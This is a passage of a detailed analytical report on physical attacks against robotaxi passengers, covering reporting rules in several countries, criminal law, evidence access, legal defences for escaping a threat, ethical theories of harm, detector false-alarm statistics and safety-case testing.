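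The American Automobile Association had proposed a more useful requirement, that companies report how often passengers used the voice link to remote staff, why they used it and how each problem ended. These reports would have covered most of the attacks in San Francisco. The commission rejected the proposal because companies handle communication differently, so the counts might not be comparable. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by their number of calls, but a weaker one to recording why passengers called.

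Attacks may also be counted in other figures. The commission's count of stopped cars that need outside help could include cars blocked by an attacker, and collision reports occasionally include attacks. In January 2018 Cruise reported to the DMV that a pedestrian had thrown himself against one of its cars, and that a taxi driver had got out and slapped the window of another.

The federal rules concern crashes. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report those involving automated driving systems. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes injury or damage. A man who only stands in front of the car causes no impact, so his act isn't a crash under this definition. If he breaks a window with his fist, a company could argue either that this is a crash or that it isn't.

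The United Nations has been preparing a regulation on automated driving to go with its rules on cybersecurity. Drafts of the regulation require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on problems after launch. These requirements concern how the system drives, so an attack that left the system working normally would probably fall outside them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses passenger safety more directly. It creates permits for automated passenger services and requires permit holders to publish reports on the steps they take to safeguard passengers. Under this requirement, they do not have to report every attack. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

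China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in 2023 that allow driverless taxis with at least one remote safety staff member for every three cars, a stricter ratio than the one in SB 1246. Companies must have emergency plans, and the car must save data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or a failure of the driving system. Blocking a working car doesn't trigger this data requirement, because it causes neither an accident nor a system failure.

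| Rules | Do they address attacks on passengers? | Must a company report an attack without a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| **California, passenger service** | Yes, the company must describe its response | Probably, but only within quarterly totals |
| **United States, crash reporting** | No | Generally not |
| **United Nations, automated driving** | Not directly | Probably not |
| **Britain, 2024 Act** | Indirectly, through reports on safeguarding passengers | Not individually under the Act itself |
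| **China, 2023 guidelines** | Indirectly, through emergency plans and remote staff | Not clearly |

### Obstruction, damage and danger

One attack can involve several crimes, each with different requirements. In California, vandalism normally requires damage or graffiti, and prosecutors can charge it as a felony once the damage reaches $400. Wilfully and maliciously blocking someone's way on a street is a lesser offence that requires no damage. Assault and criminal threats depend on what the attacker does to a person, so the man who shouted that he wanted to kill Fulop and his companions may have made a criminal threat even if he did not damage the car.

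Endangerment law varies more from place to place. Colorado has a general offence of recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury. California has no equivalent, so a prosecutor there would need a narrower charge, such as reckless driving for someone who brakes to provoke a crash. In England and Wales, it is a crime to interfere with a vehicle, or put an object on the road, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years, and prosecutors do not have to prove damage. In China, police can detain someone for up to ten days in serious cases of unlawfully stopping a vehicle.

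In Denver, whether a hostile act against a self-driving taxi is prosecuted may depend on whether it causes damage. By late November 2026, police had photographs and video of the man they believed had egged Waymo cars about 30 times since September, and had traced his Toyota Corolla to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, Stumpf reports. But a spokesperson for the district attorney's office told the Denver Post, "Because there was no damage ..." Officials were still investigating.

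Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, saying it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for each cleaning. If every egging had cost that much, the total would be about $60,000. The dispute is partly about whether cleaning and lost fares count as damage when soap and water can restore the car.

Besides throwing eggs, he blocked the cars with cones and his own vehicle, at least once with a passenger in the blocked car. Colorado has separate offences of obstructing a street and of throwing objects at vehicles, and on their face neither requires damage. In their statement, the prosecutors answered the question about vandalism but did not explain why these offences would not apply. They may have considered them too minor to pursue, or wanted better proof of who he was.

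In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with felony vandalism over four incidents in the South of Market district, according to Barmann. This case was easier because someone has to pay to replace a broken windscreen, so the damage was not in dispute. The charges do not establish his guilt.

A passenger was in the car in at least one of those incidents, but a vandalism charge is the same whether or not anyone is inside. The contrast with Denver is uncomfortable because a man can face a felony charge for breaking glass on an empty car, but may face no charge for repeatedly trapping passengers if he breaks nothing.

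### Who controls the recording

The CPUC made the safety plans public so that people could compare a company's actions with its promises. After an attack, that comparison requires evidence of what happened, and the company holds most of it. Watson asked Waymo for footage of the attack in his case and did not get it.

Barmann says police had no warrant because Waymo was not pressing charges, which is a little puzzling. In California, prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and a judge can issue a warrant for evidence of a felony. The damage from a shattered robotaxi windscreen would very likely exceed the $400 threshold for felony vandalism. The police label "malicious mischief" does not necessarily mean a trivial offence either, since the part of the state's penal code that covers vandalism has the same title.

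The difficulty is more likely to be practical. If police treat the attack as property damage, Waymo is the victim as the car's owner, and police may see little point in continuing without its cooperation. If they treated it as an assault or a threat, Watson would be the victim and Waymo would only be a witness with a recording. How an officer classifies the attack on the first night may therefore affect who ever sees that recording.

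Watson has other ways to get the footage, but they are slow or uncertain. He could sue and ask the court to order Waymo to hand it over, if the company still has it. California's privacy law lets people request the personal information a business has collected about them, but a video of two strangers hitting a windscreen may not count as information about Watson. British data protection law gives passengers a similar right, but it is similarly unclear whether that right covers images of other people.

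The CPUC is in a stronger position to obtain records. In 2020 Cruise argued that the state's electronic privacy law prevented the CPUC from demanding trip information without a warrant or a similar order. The CPUC rejected this and said it could obtain a licensed company's records even without a subpoena. It could presumably ask for Watson's footage and check whether Waymo had followed its plan.

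There may also be a sound recording. The CPUC requires companies to record conversations between passengers and remote operators, but not to share them. It is unclear whether the requirement covers Watson's pleas over the intercom, because the CPUC has since noted that the support agents who talk to passengers are not necessarily "remote operators".

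## May the car push through or break a rule to escape?

There is a good case for letting a robotaxi under attack break a traffic rule if it can escape without endangering anyone. English courts have accepted similar escapes by human drivers. Driving into a person is much harder to justify, because software can't reliably tell an attacker from a protester or a confused pensioner, and the company would have chosen that response long before anyone was in danger.

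### Four ways to respond

If the man with the hammer starts hitting the windscreen while a passenger is inside, the car can wait, break a traffic rule to leave by a clear path, creep towards him until he steps aside, or drive into him hard enough to injure him.

Waiting injures nobody outside the car, and it is the right response to almost everyone who stands in front of a robotaxi. If the car has misjudged the person, waiting only causes a delay. But waiting lets the attacker decide how long the attack lasts, which was about six minutes for Fulop and ten for Watson. It also relies on locked doors and strong glass, which are little help against fire.

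The car might have a clear way out if it crosses a solid line, reverses up a one-way street or drives over an empty stretch of pavement. Most traffic rules exist to stop people from hitting each other, so breaking one does little harm when nobody is nearby. But the car may have failed to detect somebody, perhaps because the attacker has damaged a sensor. People on a pavement don't expect a car there and may not look. Pranksters might also discover that banging on the bonnet makes a robotaxi run a red light, and do it for fun.

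In 2018 *Automated Vehicles*, a British consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, raised the problem of pedestrians who block a driverless car. In the summary, the commissions ask when it might be appropriate to "edge through" them. They expected such measures to be controversial and had not reached a conclusion, according to London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*, which carries a Forbes article. The article compares the question to asking housebreakers whether burglary is now acceptable. That seems unfair, because human drivers often edge through crowds, for instance when leaving a football ground.

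Creeping forward clears a path when people are free to move and want to avoid the car. In a packed crowd, those at the front may have no room to step back, and someone who wants a confrontation may stand still. Once the car touches a person, it is using force and could injure them, even at walking pace.

The case for using force likely to injure an attacker is strongest when he is about to kill the passenger and the car has no other way to escape. Most people would probably say her safety should come before his. But a car is a poor tool for defending anyone, since it can't grab the attacker's arm or push him away from the window. If he is standing beside the car and the road is clear, it could drive off without aiming at him. If he is in front, driving at him may also injure anyone behind him.

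### What a human driver may do

English judges have dealt with a situation very like Fulop's. A gang of 20 to 30 youths threatened to kill Mark Willer and banged on his car. He drove slowly along the pavement and through a small gap in front of a shopping precinct, according to *Regina v Willer (Mark Edward)*, a case summary. The trial judge refused to let him rely on necessity, and he received ten penalty points for reckless driving. In 1986 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the defence of duress should have been available to him, as e-lawresources' *R v Willer (1986) 83 Cr App R 225 Court of Appeal* explains.

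English lawyers call this kind of necessity "duress of circumstances". According to *Regina v Conway*, a summary of a 1988 case, it covers a driver who was forced by circumstances to drive as he did to avoid death or serious injury to himself or someone else. Conway's passenger had recently escaped a shooting in which he was the intended victim. When Conway saw a car following them, he mistook the men inside for the attackers and fled at great speed. The men were plain-clothes police officers, as e-lawresources' *R v Conway [1988] 3 All ER 1025* reports. Conway said he had ignored a No Entry sign because he panicked, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free archive of court decisions. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury should have considered the defence.

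A driver can therefore be wrong about the threat and still have a defence, provided the fear is reasonable. The test in *Regina v Martin (Colin)* compares the driver's response with that of "a sober person of reasonable firmness" who shares his characteristics. Under *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally*, the prosecution must disprove the defence once the driver has properly raised it.

The defence of necessity lasts only as long as the danger. In a drink-driving case from 1990, a man got into his car to escape an attack in a pub car park, and the attackers hit and kicked the car. He then drove all the way home, between one and a half and two miles. *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown*, a later judgment published by The National Archives, quotes the judge, who could see how necessity covered part of the journey. On the same reasoning, a robotaxi that broke a rule to get away would have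 to go back to normal driving as soon as its passenger was safe.

Necessity is a defence to breaking a rule, whatever caused the danger, while self-defence and defence of others cover force against the person who poses the threat. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. California's Penal Code lets "any other person" resist enough to prevent an offence against someone who is about to be injured. The defences can overlap. In a Northern Ireland driving case published by Judiciary NI, the defendant's lawyer argued that the judge had considered only duress of circumstances, although the judge's findings also supported self-defence.

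A driver who injures someone while escaping is not always guilty of a crime. In R v Cairns (1999), youths surrounded a car and one climbed onto the bonnet. The driver set off with the youth still there, and the youth fell under the car and injured his spine. The Court of Appeal quashed the driver's conviction because he needed only to have reasonably believed he was in danger, even if the youths meant him no harm. The law excuses little beyond this, and the excuse depends on what a frightened driver believed at the time.

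### Decisions made in advance or from a distance

Lawyers distinguish a justified act, which was not wrong in the circumstances, from an excused one, which was wrong but for which the person was not to blame, for instance because fear overwhelmed him. If necessity were only an excuse for people under pressure, it could not cover an escape that engineers had planned in advance, because robotaxi software doesn't panic and the people who write it are not under attack.

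The philosopher Santoni de Sio has proposed using the law of necessity to decide how a driverless car should act when somebody is bound to get hurt. According to *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* (2018), which discusses his proposal, he hoped people could agree on this approach even while disagreeing about moral principles.

English law justifies a deliberate killing only very rarely. In 1884 judges held that two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, had committed murder when they killed a dying boy for food. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one, because both would otherwise have died within months. That decision was not made in panic, but it relied on medical evidence about two known patients, whereas a programmer decides about strangers in situations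 that no court has examined.

The law more readily excuses damage to property. In Ruiz v. Forman (1974), an American court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid a collision. A similar argument could apply to a robotaxi that knocked down a fence to save its passenger.

A driver has a duty to protect people even when they are at fault. In Goddard and Walker v Greenwood (2003), an English court put 80% of the blame on a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights. The driver still had to pay the rest, because drivers must keep a lookout even when they have a green light. A protester who stands illegally in the road therefore keeps most of the law's protection.

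If a robotaxi hurt someone during an escape, any defendant would have to be a person or a company, because a car cannot be one. A passenger would not be legally responsible unless she ordered the escape, for example by pressing an escape button, if robotaxis ever had one.

A remote driver, like those Tesla employs, has the best claim to a defence. He watches the attack as it happens, and both Conway's defence and the Californian rule extend to protecting someone else. But he is in no danger himself, so a court may expect calmer judgement from him than from Willer. He would also have to show good reason to trust the video feed. It is less clear whether a Waymo agent who only proposes a path could claim a defence, because the car makes the final decision.

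The engineers and their company have the weakest claim, because they act months earlier and face no threat. In the nearest precedent, People v. Ceballos (1974), a Californian had rigged a pistol to fire when someone opened his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. The state's Supreme Court upheld the man's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon, partly because such a device has no discretion and might just as easily shoot a child or a firefighter.

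Although a robotaxi has far more information than a pistol rigged to a tripwire, the same worry applies to software that drives into a person whenever a threat score passes a threshold. It hardly applies to software that escapes down an empty street, because a mistake there would usually hurt nobody.

### How much protection an attacker keeps

The simplest moral position is that everyone's safety counts equally, so the car should do whatever causes the least total harm. The software then doesn't have to judge anyone's character, but three attackers count for more than one passenger. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines three robbers trying to kill an innocent person for her wallet. He thinks killing all three is permissible if nothing else will save her, because they have forfeited their right not to be harmed in that way.

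The Ethics Centre describes a driver who plays chicken with an automated car by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. It seems absurd to put the car's passengers at risk to avoid a crash the driver is causing on purpose.

Kauppinen therefore gives less protection to people who are responsible for the danger. In his account, a person is responsible if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that she was creating a real risk, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. This makes her "liable" to harm, meaning that if somebody has to bear the risk, making her bear it doesn't wrong her. Being liable doesn't mean that she deserves the harm. The more responsible she is, the larger her share of the risk should be.

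Two of Kauppinen's examples show that what a driver should do depends on what the people in the road know. In the first, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck, which can avoid them only by hitting a man on the footpath. Kauppinen argues that the driver must not swerve, even though this puts three people at risk instead of one. In the second, a misleading sign has sent three marathon runners onto a road open to traffic. They could not have known the road was open, so they keep their full protection, and the driver should steer towards the one man to save them.

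Another approach gives bystanders extra protection, whoever is at fault. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that the car should minimize harm among people already involved in a crash but should not bring in uninvolved people, such as customers in a roadside café. One argument for minimizing total harm is that self-interested people who don't know where they will be in a crash would choose that rule. Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would support killing a healthy person to give his organs to several patients.

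Hübner and White leave open what "uninvolved" means, which is crucial when someone attacks the car. It could mean anyone who would be unharmed if the car did nothing. A man smashing the window would then count as uninvolved and get extra protection, which is surely not what they had in mind. It could also mean anyone who can reasonably expect to be safe where he is and has not accepted the risks of traffic. An attacker has a much weaker claim under that definition. Their proposal deals with crashes, and to cover assaults it needs something like Kauppinen's account of responsibility.

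A company might also owe its passengers special protection because it sold them the ride. In United States v. Holmes (1842), a case about a crew that threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, an American judge similarly told the jury that sailors owed passengers more than they owed themselves. This reasoning supports spending money on rescue teams and sacrificing the car, but not harming strangers, who never agreed to anything.

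Kauppinen goes further and gives a bystander priority over the passenger. If a self-driving car goes out of control through nobody's fault, he argues, the programmer should direct most of the risk to the user, who chose to travel by car, rather than to someone sunbathing in a park. He suggests the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking the user's life and a one-in-five chance of risking the sunbather's. In an attack, most of the responsibility shifts to the attacker, but the passenger's claim against a bystander doesn't get stronger.

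The table applies these positions to four people who might be near the car. The entries are interpretations, since none of these works discusses a robotaxi under attack.

| Position | Violent attacker | Peaceful protester | Confused person | Bystander behind the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal protection for everyone** | Force only if it reduces total injury | Wait | Wait | Counts the same as the passenger and the attacker |
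| **Less protection for those who create the danger** | Proportionate force if nothing gentler would work | Wait, since nobody has to get hurt | Full protection, because he doesn't understand the risk | Full protection |
| **Extra protection for the uninvolved** | Depends on the meaning of "uninvolved" | Probably involved, but waiting harms nobody | Probably involved, but waiting harms nobody | Off limits, even to save several people |
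| **Special duty to passengers** | Force justified sooner | Look harder for another way out | Look harder for another way out | At risk if the company takes the duty too far |

On all these views, the car should not injure the protester or the confused man. The protester is responsible for the delay, but nobody needs to be injured as long as the car can wait. If a passenger were having a heart attack, the delay would become dangerous, but even then it would be better to take a clear path or call an ambulance than to push through people.

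The positions differ only on the violent attacker, and the most plausible view is that he loses some protection. But the car can act on this only if it or its staff can identify him. Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future cars could judge responsibility, because that requires a human ability to read subtle cues about what people know and intend.

### A detector that is right 99% of the time

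An invented example shows how hard the identification is. Suppose robotaxis stop one million times with a person ahead, and in 100 of those stops the person is hostile. A detector gives the correct answer 99% of the time for hostile people and for harmless ones alike. It catches 99 of the 100 hostile people. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. The chance that an alarm is real is

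$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

About 1% of alarms are real, even though the detector is 99% accurate. Harmless people are so much more common than hostile ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Now suppose that one in ten of the real attacks would seriously injure the passenger unless the car acted, and that acting always prevents this. Responding to every alarm would then save about 10 passengers from serious injury. How many people it would hurt depends on the response:

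| Response to every alarm | Assumed chance of seriously injuring someone outside | Harmless people seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive into the person** | 1 in 2 | About 5,000 |
| **Creep until the person moves** | 1 in 100 | About 100 |
| **Leave by a clear path** | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 |

In this example, a response does more good than harm only if it seriously injures someone less than about once in 1,000 uses. Escaping along a truly clear path could meet that standard, and its other drawbacks are small. In 9,999 cases the car would break a traffic rule for no reason and perhaps puzzle its passenger. A company would have to prove the assumed figure of one in 10,000, because an escape over a busy pavement at night could be far more dangerous.

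Even a much better detector would not justify using force. At 99.99% accuracy, about 100 alarms would be real and 100 would be false. Driving into people would still save only about 10 passengers and seriously injure about 50 harmless people.

Asking the passenger would help more. Suppose passengers press an emergency button in 90% of the real attacks that the original detector catches, but in only one in 1,000 of its false alarms. If the car acts only when it has both signals, it responds to about 89 real attacks and 10 false alarms, so about 90% of its responses are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because a stranger whom the software wrongly flags may well frighten the passenger too. Even at 90%, about one response in ten would involve an innocent person, which is acceptable if the car only takes a detour but far too often if it uses force.

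False alarms would also affect some people more than others. Someone who shouts at traffic because he is ill, or who stumbles against the bonnet, is more likely than a commuter to look like an attacker. A detector could therefore make most of its mistakes with confused people, who most deserve patience.

Given these numbers, a company also could not excuse itself by pointing to Conway's mistake. He made one error in a few frightening minutes, and a jury could find it reasonable. A company that used the original detector would know before the first trip that about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Kauppinen accepts that society tolerates some violations of people's rights when this greatly reduces overall harm, but here the violations would cause most of the harm.

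### What official rules say about ranking people

Germany has the most detailed official rules on the subject. An ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules in 2017. The car must put human life above animals and property. It must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features, or offset one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, however. Those who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission also thought that nobody could fully standardize in advance a real choice between one life and another.

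The ban on personal features does not settle how to treat an attacker, because attacking someone is an action, not a trait like age. German constitutional law recognises a similar distinction. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people on board, but it did not extend its objection about human dignity to a plane carrying only the attackers. The ethics commission did not apply this distinction to cars. Its rule on attacks covers hacking and other weaknesses in the system, not physical attacks.

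Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, as it might when escaping an attack, it must enter a minimal risk condition. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor orders that would endanger other people in traffic or bystanders.

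This arrangement works fairly well when the car has a clear path to escape, since a person checks the situation before the car moves. It may be too slow for an attack that lasts only moments, and it practically rules out creeping through a crowd. The Act requires manufacturers to protect the car's electronics from attack, but it has no special provision for an assault on the passengers.

The European Commission's expert group on driverless cars made 20 recommendations in 2020, none of which deals with people who attack the car. The group thought that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be ethical if it resulted from spreading risk fairly among road users throughout normal driving, and it did not want a list of whom to hit. It also recommended investigating when a car might justifiably break a traffic rule, which could help a company defend an escape that broke a rule but hurt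 nobody.

ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), is the international guidance on ethics for self-driving cars. It lists considerations for developers but does not set the outcome of any ethical decision, and companies may certify themselves against it. It covers unavoidable collisions and exceptions to rules. Its central tool is a "driving action policy", a condition that must be true before the car may act. A developer could use one to require that the pavement is empty and the passenger has called for help before the car mounts the kerb.

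However, the external dangers that ISO lists are other vehicles, vulnerable road users, animals and the road environment, down to potholes and haze. It does not mention hostile people. UL 4600 also leaves the ethical choice to the developer. The ISO guidance formally applies only to "level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves wherever a human could. This excludes today's robotaxis, which are level 4 because they serve a limited operational design domain.

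## Can a safety case cover attackers and moral choices?

A safety case can cover attackers if the company includes them in its claims and tests its defences against people trying to beat them. It can also record a moral choice and show that the car follows it, but it can't show that the choice is right. Waymo's published evidence is mostly about crashes, and a low crash rate is weak evidence of how well its cars withstand attacks.

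### What Waymo publishes

Waymo has described its safety argument in public since 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) starts from the avoidance of unreasonable risk, the principle behind ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Staff review the evidence before a release, then monitor whether the cars still meet the metrics behind the approval. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads.

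According to its Safety Impact page, Waymo breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses its claims and evidence before it deploys. The criteria cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving and the operation of the service. Attacks on passengers would fit under operation, but the page does not mention them.

Part of the evidence is about collision avoidance, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond.

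The 82% figure is the relevant one for provocation, because somebody else creates the danger. But the drivers who caused those crashes weren't trying to defeat a Waymo's driving system, whereas a hostile driver can watch how the car reacts and try again.

### What the crash figures count

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimated reduction is 95%, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58.

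These differences are large, come from peer-reviewed methods, and have persisted as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, after 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations, including that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. That matters when comparing crash rates but has little bearing on attacks, because the known attacks on passengers happened on such roads.

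The figures come from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo counts crashes in which something touched its car, but leaves out legally parked cars because police crash data treat them as fixed objects. It groups the rest by injury, airbag deployment and 11 types of crash. None of these types covers an assault or a passenger who can't leave, and the figures don't measure fear.

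| Event | Does it count as an injury crash? |
|---|---|
| A driver brakes to provoke a collision and injures someone | Yes, but it looks like any other collision |
| A man punches the windows for six minutes (Fulop) | No, because he injures nobody |
| Two men crack the windscreen and the glass may cut the passenger (Watson) | Only if the company reports the blows as a crash and the cut as an injury |
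| A crowd burns a row of parked, empty cars (Los Angeles) | No |

The breakdown by crash type shows one possible sign of provocation. Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, is for collisions in which the front of one vehicle hits the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had about 169. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

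Drivers who brake in front of robotaxis on purpose would add to this number. So would inattentive drivers who hit robotaxis from behind, and they are the more likely explanation because even a very careful car can do little about them. Other types of crash have also fallen more than rear-end crashes, which by itself raises the rear-end share.

Outsiders could investigate this using a file Waymo publishes that links its cases to the federal reports, which include a short account of each crash. They could read the accounts of the rear-end collisions and mark the ones that look deliberate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies without needing their mileage. The same approach would show what share of crashes looked deliberate, but not how often such crashes happened, and it would miss every attack that didn't involve a crash.

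The risk of attack should be compared with that in ordinary taxis, where the driver can also be a threat. This would require assault rates for both services. Waymo reports that it has found no public data on taxis and ride-hailing that would allow a comparison even for crashes.

### If nobody has died in 271 million miles

Suppose no attacker has killed anyone in those 271.3 million miles. This is an assumption because Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and a stabbing in a stopped car would not be in the crash data. But a killing would almost certainly have made the news, so zero is plausible.

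Zero deaths does not mean zero risk. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing none is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{271.3 \text{ million}} \approx 1.1 \text{ per 100 million miles}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record this long would be less than one in twenty.

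The bound is about as high as the death rate from all road crashes in the United States, roughly one per 100 million miles, so even a record with no deaths from attacks does not rule out that attacks on robotaxis are as deadly per mile as ordinary traffic. At 4 million miles a week, the bound allows for about 2.3 deaths a year. To lower the bound to one death per billion miles, Waymo would have to drive at that pace for another 13 years without a death from an attack.

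The true bound is probably weaker still, because attacks are not independent and their rate is not constant. Waymo's own confidence intervals also assume independent events at a constant rate. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, since a driver misjudging a junction in Phoenix doesn't make the same mistake more likely in Atlanta. But a person who films a successful attack may well inspire others. If deadly attacks came in waves that each killed five people before the company or the police stopped them, the absence of any wave so far would give a bound of 1.1 waves, or 5.5 deaths, per 100 million miles.

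The rate can also change suddenly. If somebody discovered in July how to open a locked robotaxi, the miles driven before July would be almost useless for estimating the risk in August.

Miles are a poor unit for this risk because a car that attackers hold for ten minutes adds no distance, while a car driving empty between trips adds miles with no passenger to attack. A third of the miles come from the Phoenix area, but the best-documented attacks on passengers happened mostly in San Francisco. Counting only the San Francisco Bay Area's 82.4 million miles raises the bound to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles.

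### Testing against someone who wants to win

It helps to split the risk into two parts:

$$N = A \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of passengers attackers harm in a year, $A$ is the number of attacks, and $f$ is the fraction of attacks in which the car's defences fail. A company can't control $A$, but it can measure $f$ before anyone gets hurt.

Staged attacks measure the failure rate most directly. On a closed course, actors block a car and hit its windows while observers time how long the staff take to notice and record what they do next. The rule of three works better here because the testers decide how many trials to run. If the defences hold in all 60 staged attacks, the failure rate is probably below 5%. The company can repeat the test after each software or policy change.

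But this figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Sixty repetitions of one man punching a window would provide no evidence about an attack by two men with a crowbar. The actors should be free to improvise, and the remote staff shouldn't know that a test is under way. A dummy should replace the actor whenever the car might move towards him.

Adversarial scenario tests are cheaper. Software searches thousands of simulated situations for one in which the car makes a bad decision. Wan and colleagues' tool found nine flaws in open-source planners this way. Such a search can prove that a flaw exists, but finding none is only some evidence of safety, and only for the kinds of situation the software can generate. For example, a simulator may include pedestrians who step into the road at the worst moment but none who attack the car with a brick.

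In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the car's software or the company's network with the company's permission. Here too, a break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that one team could not get in with the time and tools it had. Test results for last year's software are also weak evidence about this year's version.

An independent audit can show whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. Waymo reports that an outside body audited its remote assistance and found that it follows the industry's best practices. This is useful evidence about routine requests for help, but Waymo's summary does not mention attacks. An audit could confirm that every agent had completed the training without showing that the training helps passengers during an attack.

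Incident monitoring is the only one of these methods that observes real attackers, but it estimates rates poorly. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of self-driving car incidents reported in a public database by the 23.4 million miles such cars drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, which implies about 39 incidents. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell slightly, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance. The incidents also came from several places, but the mileage covers only California.

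With so few incidents, one persistent person can distort the figures. Officials link one man in Denver to at least 30 eggings, which could nearly double a count of 39. Monitoring is more useful for spotting new methods of attack, because a company that sees the first case of one can add it to its staged attacks the following week.

### Bringing ethics into the argument

All these methods test whether a defence works, but they cannot determine whether the car should use it, for instance whether it may drive across a pavement to get away. Several researchers have tried to bring such questions into the safety argument.

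Menon and Alexander's *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a process for writing an ethics assurance case. The process translates ethical principles into design decisions and safety procedures, so that a company can show that its car reflects a stated ethical position. If Waymo's position were that its cars must never risk injuring a pedestrian to rescue a passenger, an assessor could check whether the software and the staff's instructions matched it. A company with the opposite position could pass the same check, so the process is useful for making the choice visible, but someone still has to defend that choice.

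Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to use it. The argument that a system meets this standard has four main parts: benefits, harms, human autonomy, and whether all three are distributed fairly. A supporting part covers transparency.

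Porter and colleagues use the example of an imagined robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. The possible harms include anxiety and stress as well as physical injury, so Fulop's six minutes of fear would count even though the man never reached him. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm or how much of it is tolerable.

The example includes no attacker, but one of its requirements would help an attacker. It says people near the car should be able to stop it if it malfunctions, which is sensible when the software is at fault but gives anyone on the street power over the passenger. Another requirement, that the car respond to what its users consider important, favours the passenger. Porter and colleagues suggest that someone riding alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party. By the same reasoning, Watson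 could have wanted his car to respond to the man striding towards it.

Porter and colleagues' test of fairness, that no group should carry only risk, also applies to a robotaxi escaping an attack. If the car may mount the pavement to save its passengers, people who walk there and never ride in one take on a new risk for someone else's benefit. Porter and colleagues would require the company to redesign the rule, or to give those people some benefit or compensation. They want representatives of the affected groups to discuss such trade-offs until everyone can accept the result. The choice of representatives would matter, because people who sleep on the street are among the least likely to be invited, even though they are among those most likely to be near a robotaxi at 3 a.m.

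In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen point out that "harm" in ISO 26262 means physical injury to people. They propose a much wider term, "loss", which covers any adverse outcome, including damage to the car and harm to society, regardless of who is to blame. A company that used this definition could not leave Watson's attack out of its safety case on the grounds that two criminals caused it.

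They also want companies to meet a set of safety constraints rather than minimise total harm. If a driving system halved all road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would rightly object. Similarly, if rescuing trapped passengers were a constraint, a company with no good plan for doing so could not make up for that by preventing 841 injury crashes.

Koopman and Widen do not discuss attackers, and they leave the relation between safety and cybersecurity for later work. But they warn that companies have a strong incentive to interpret vague definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. That is a good reason to name attackers explicitly instead of relying on a broad word to cover them.

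### Blame as a number

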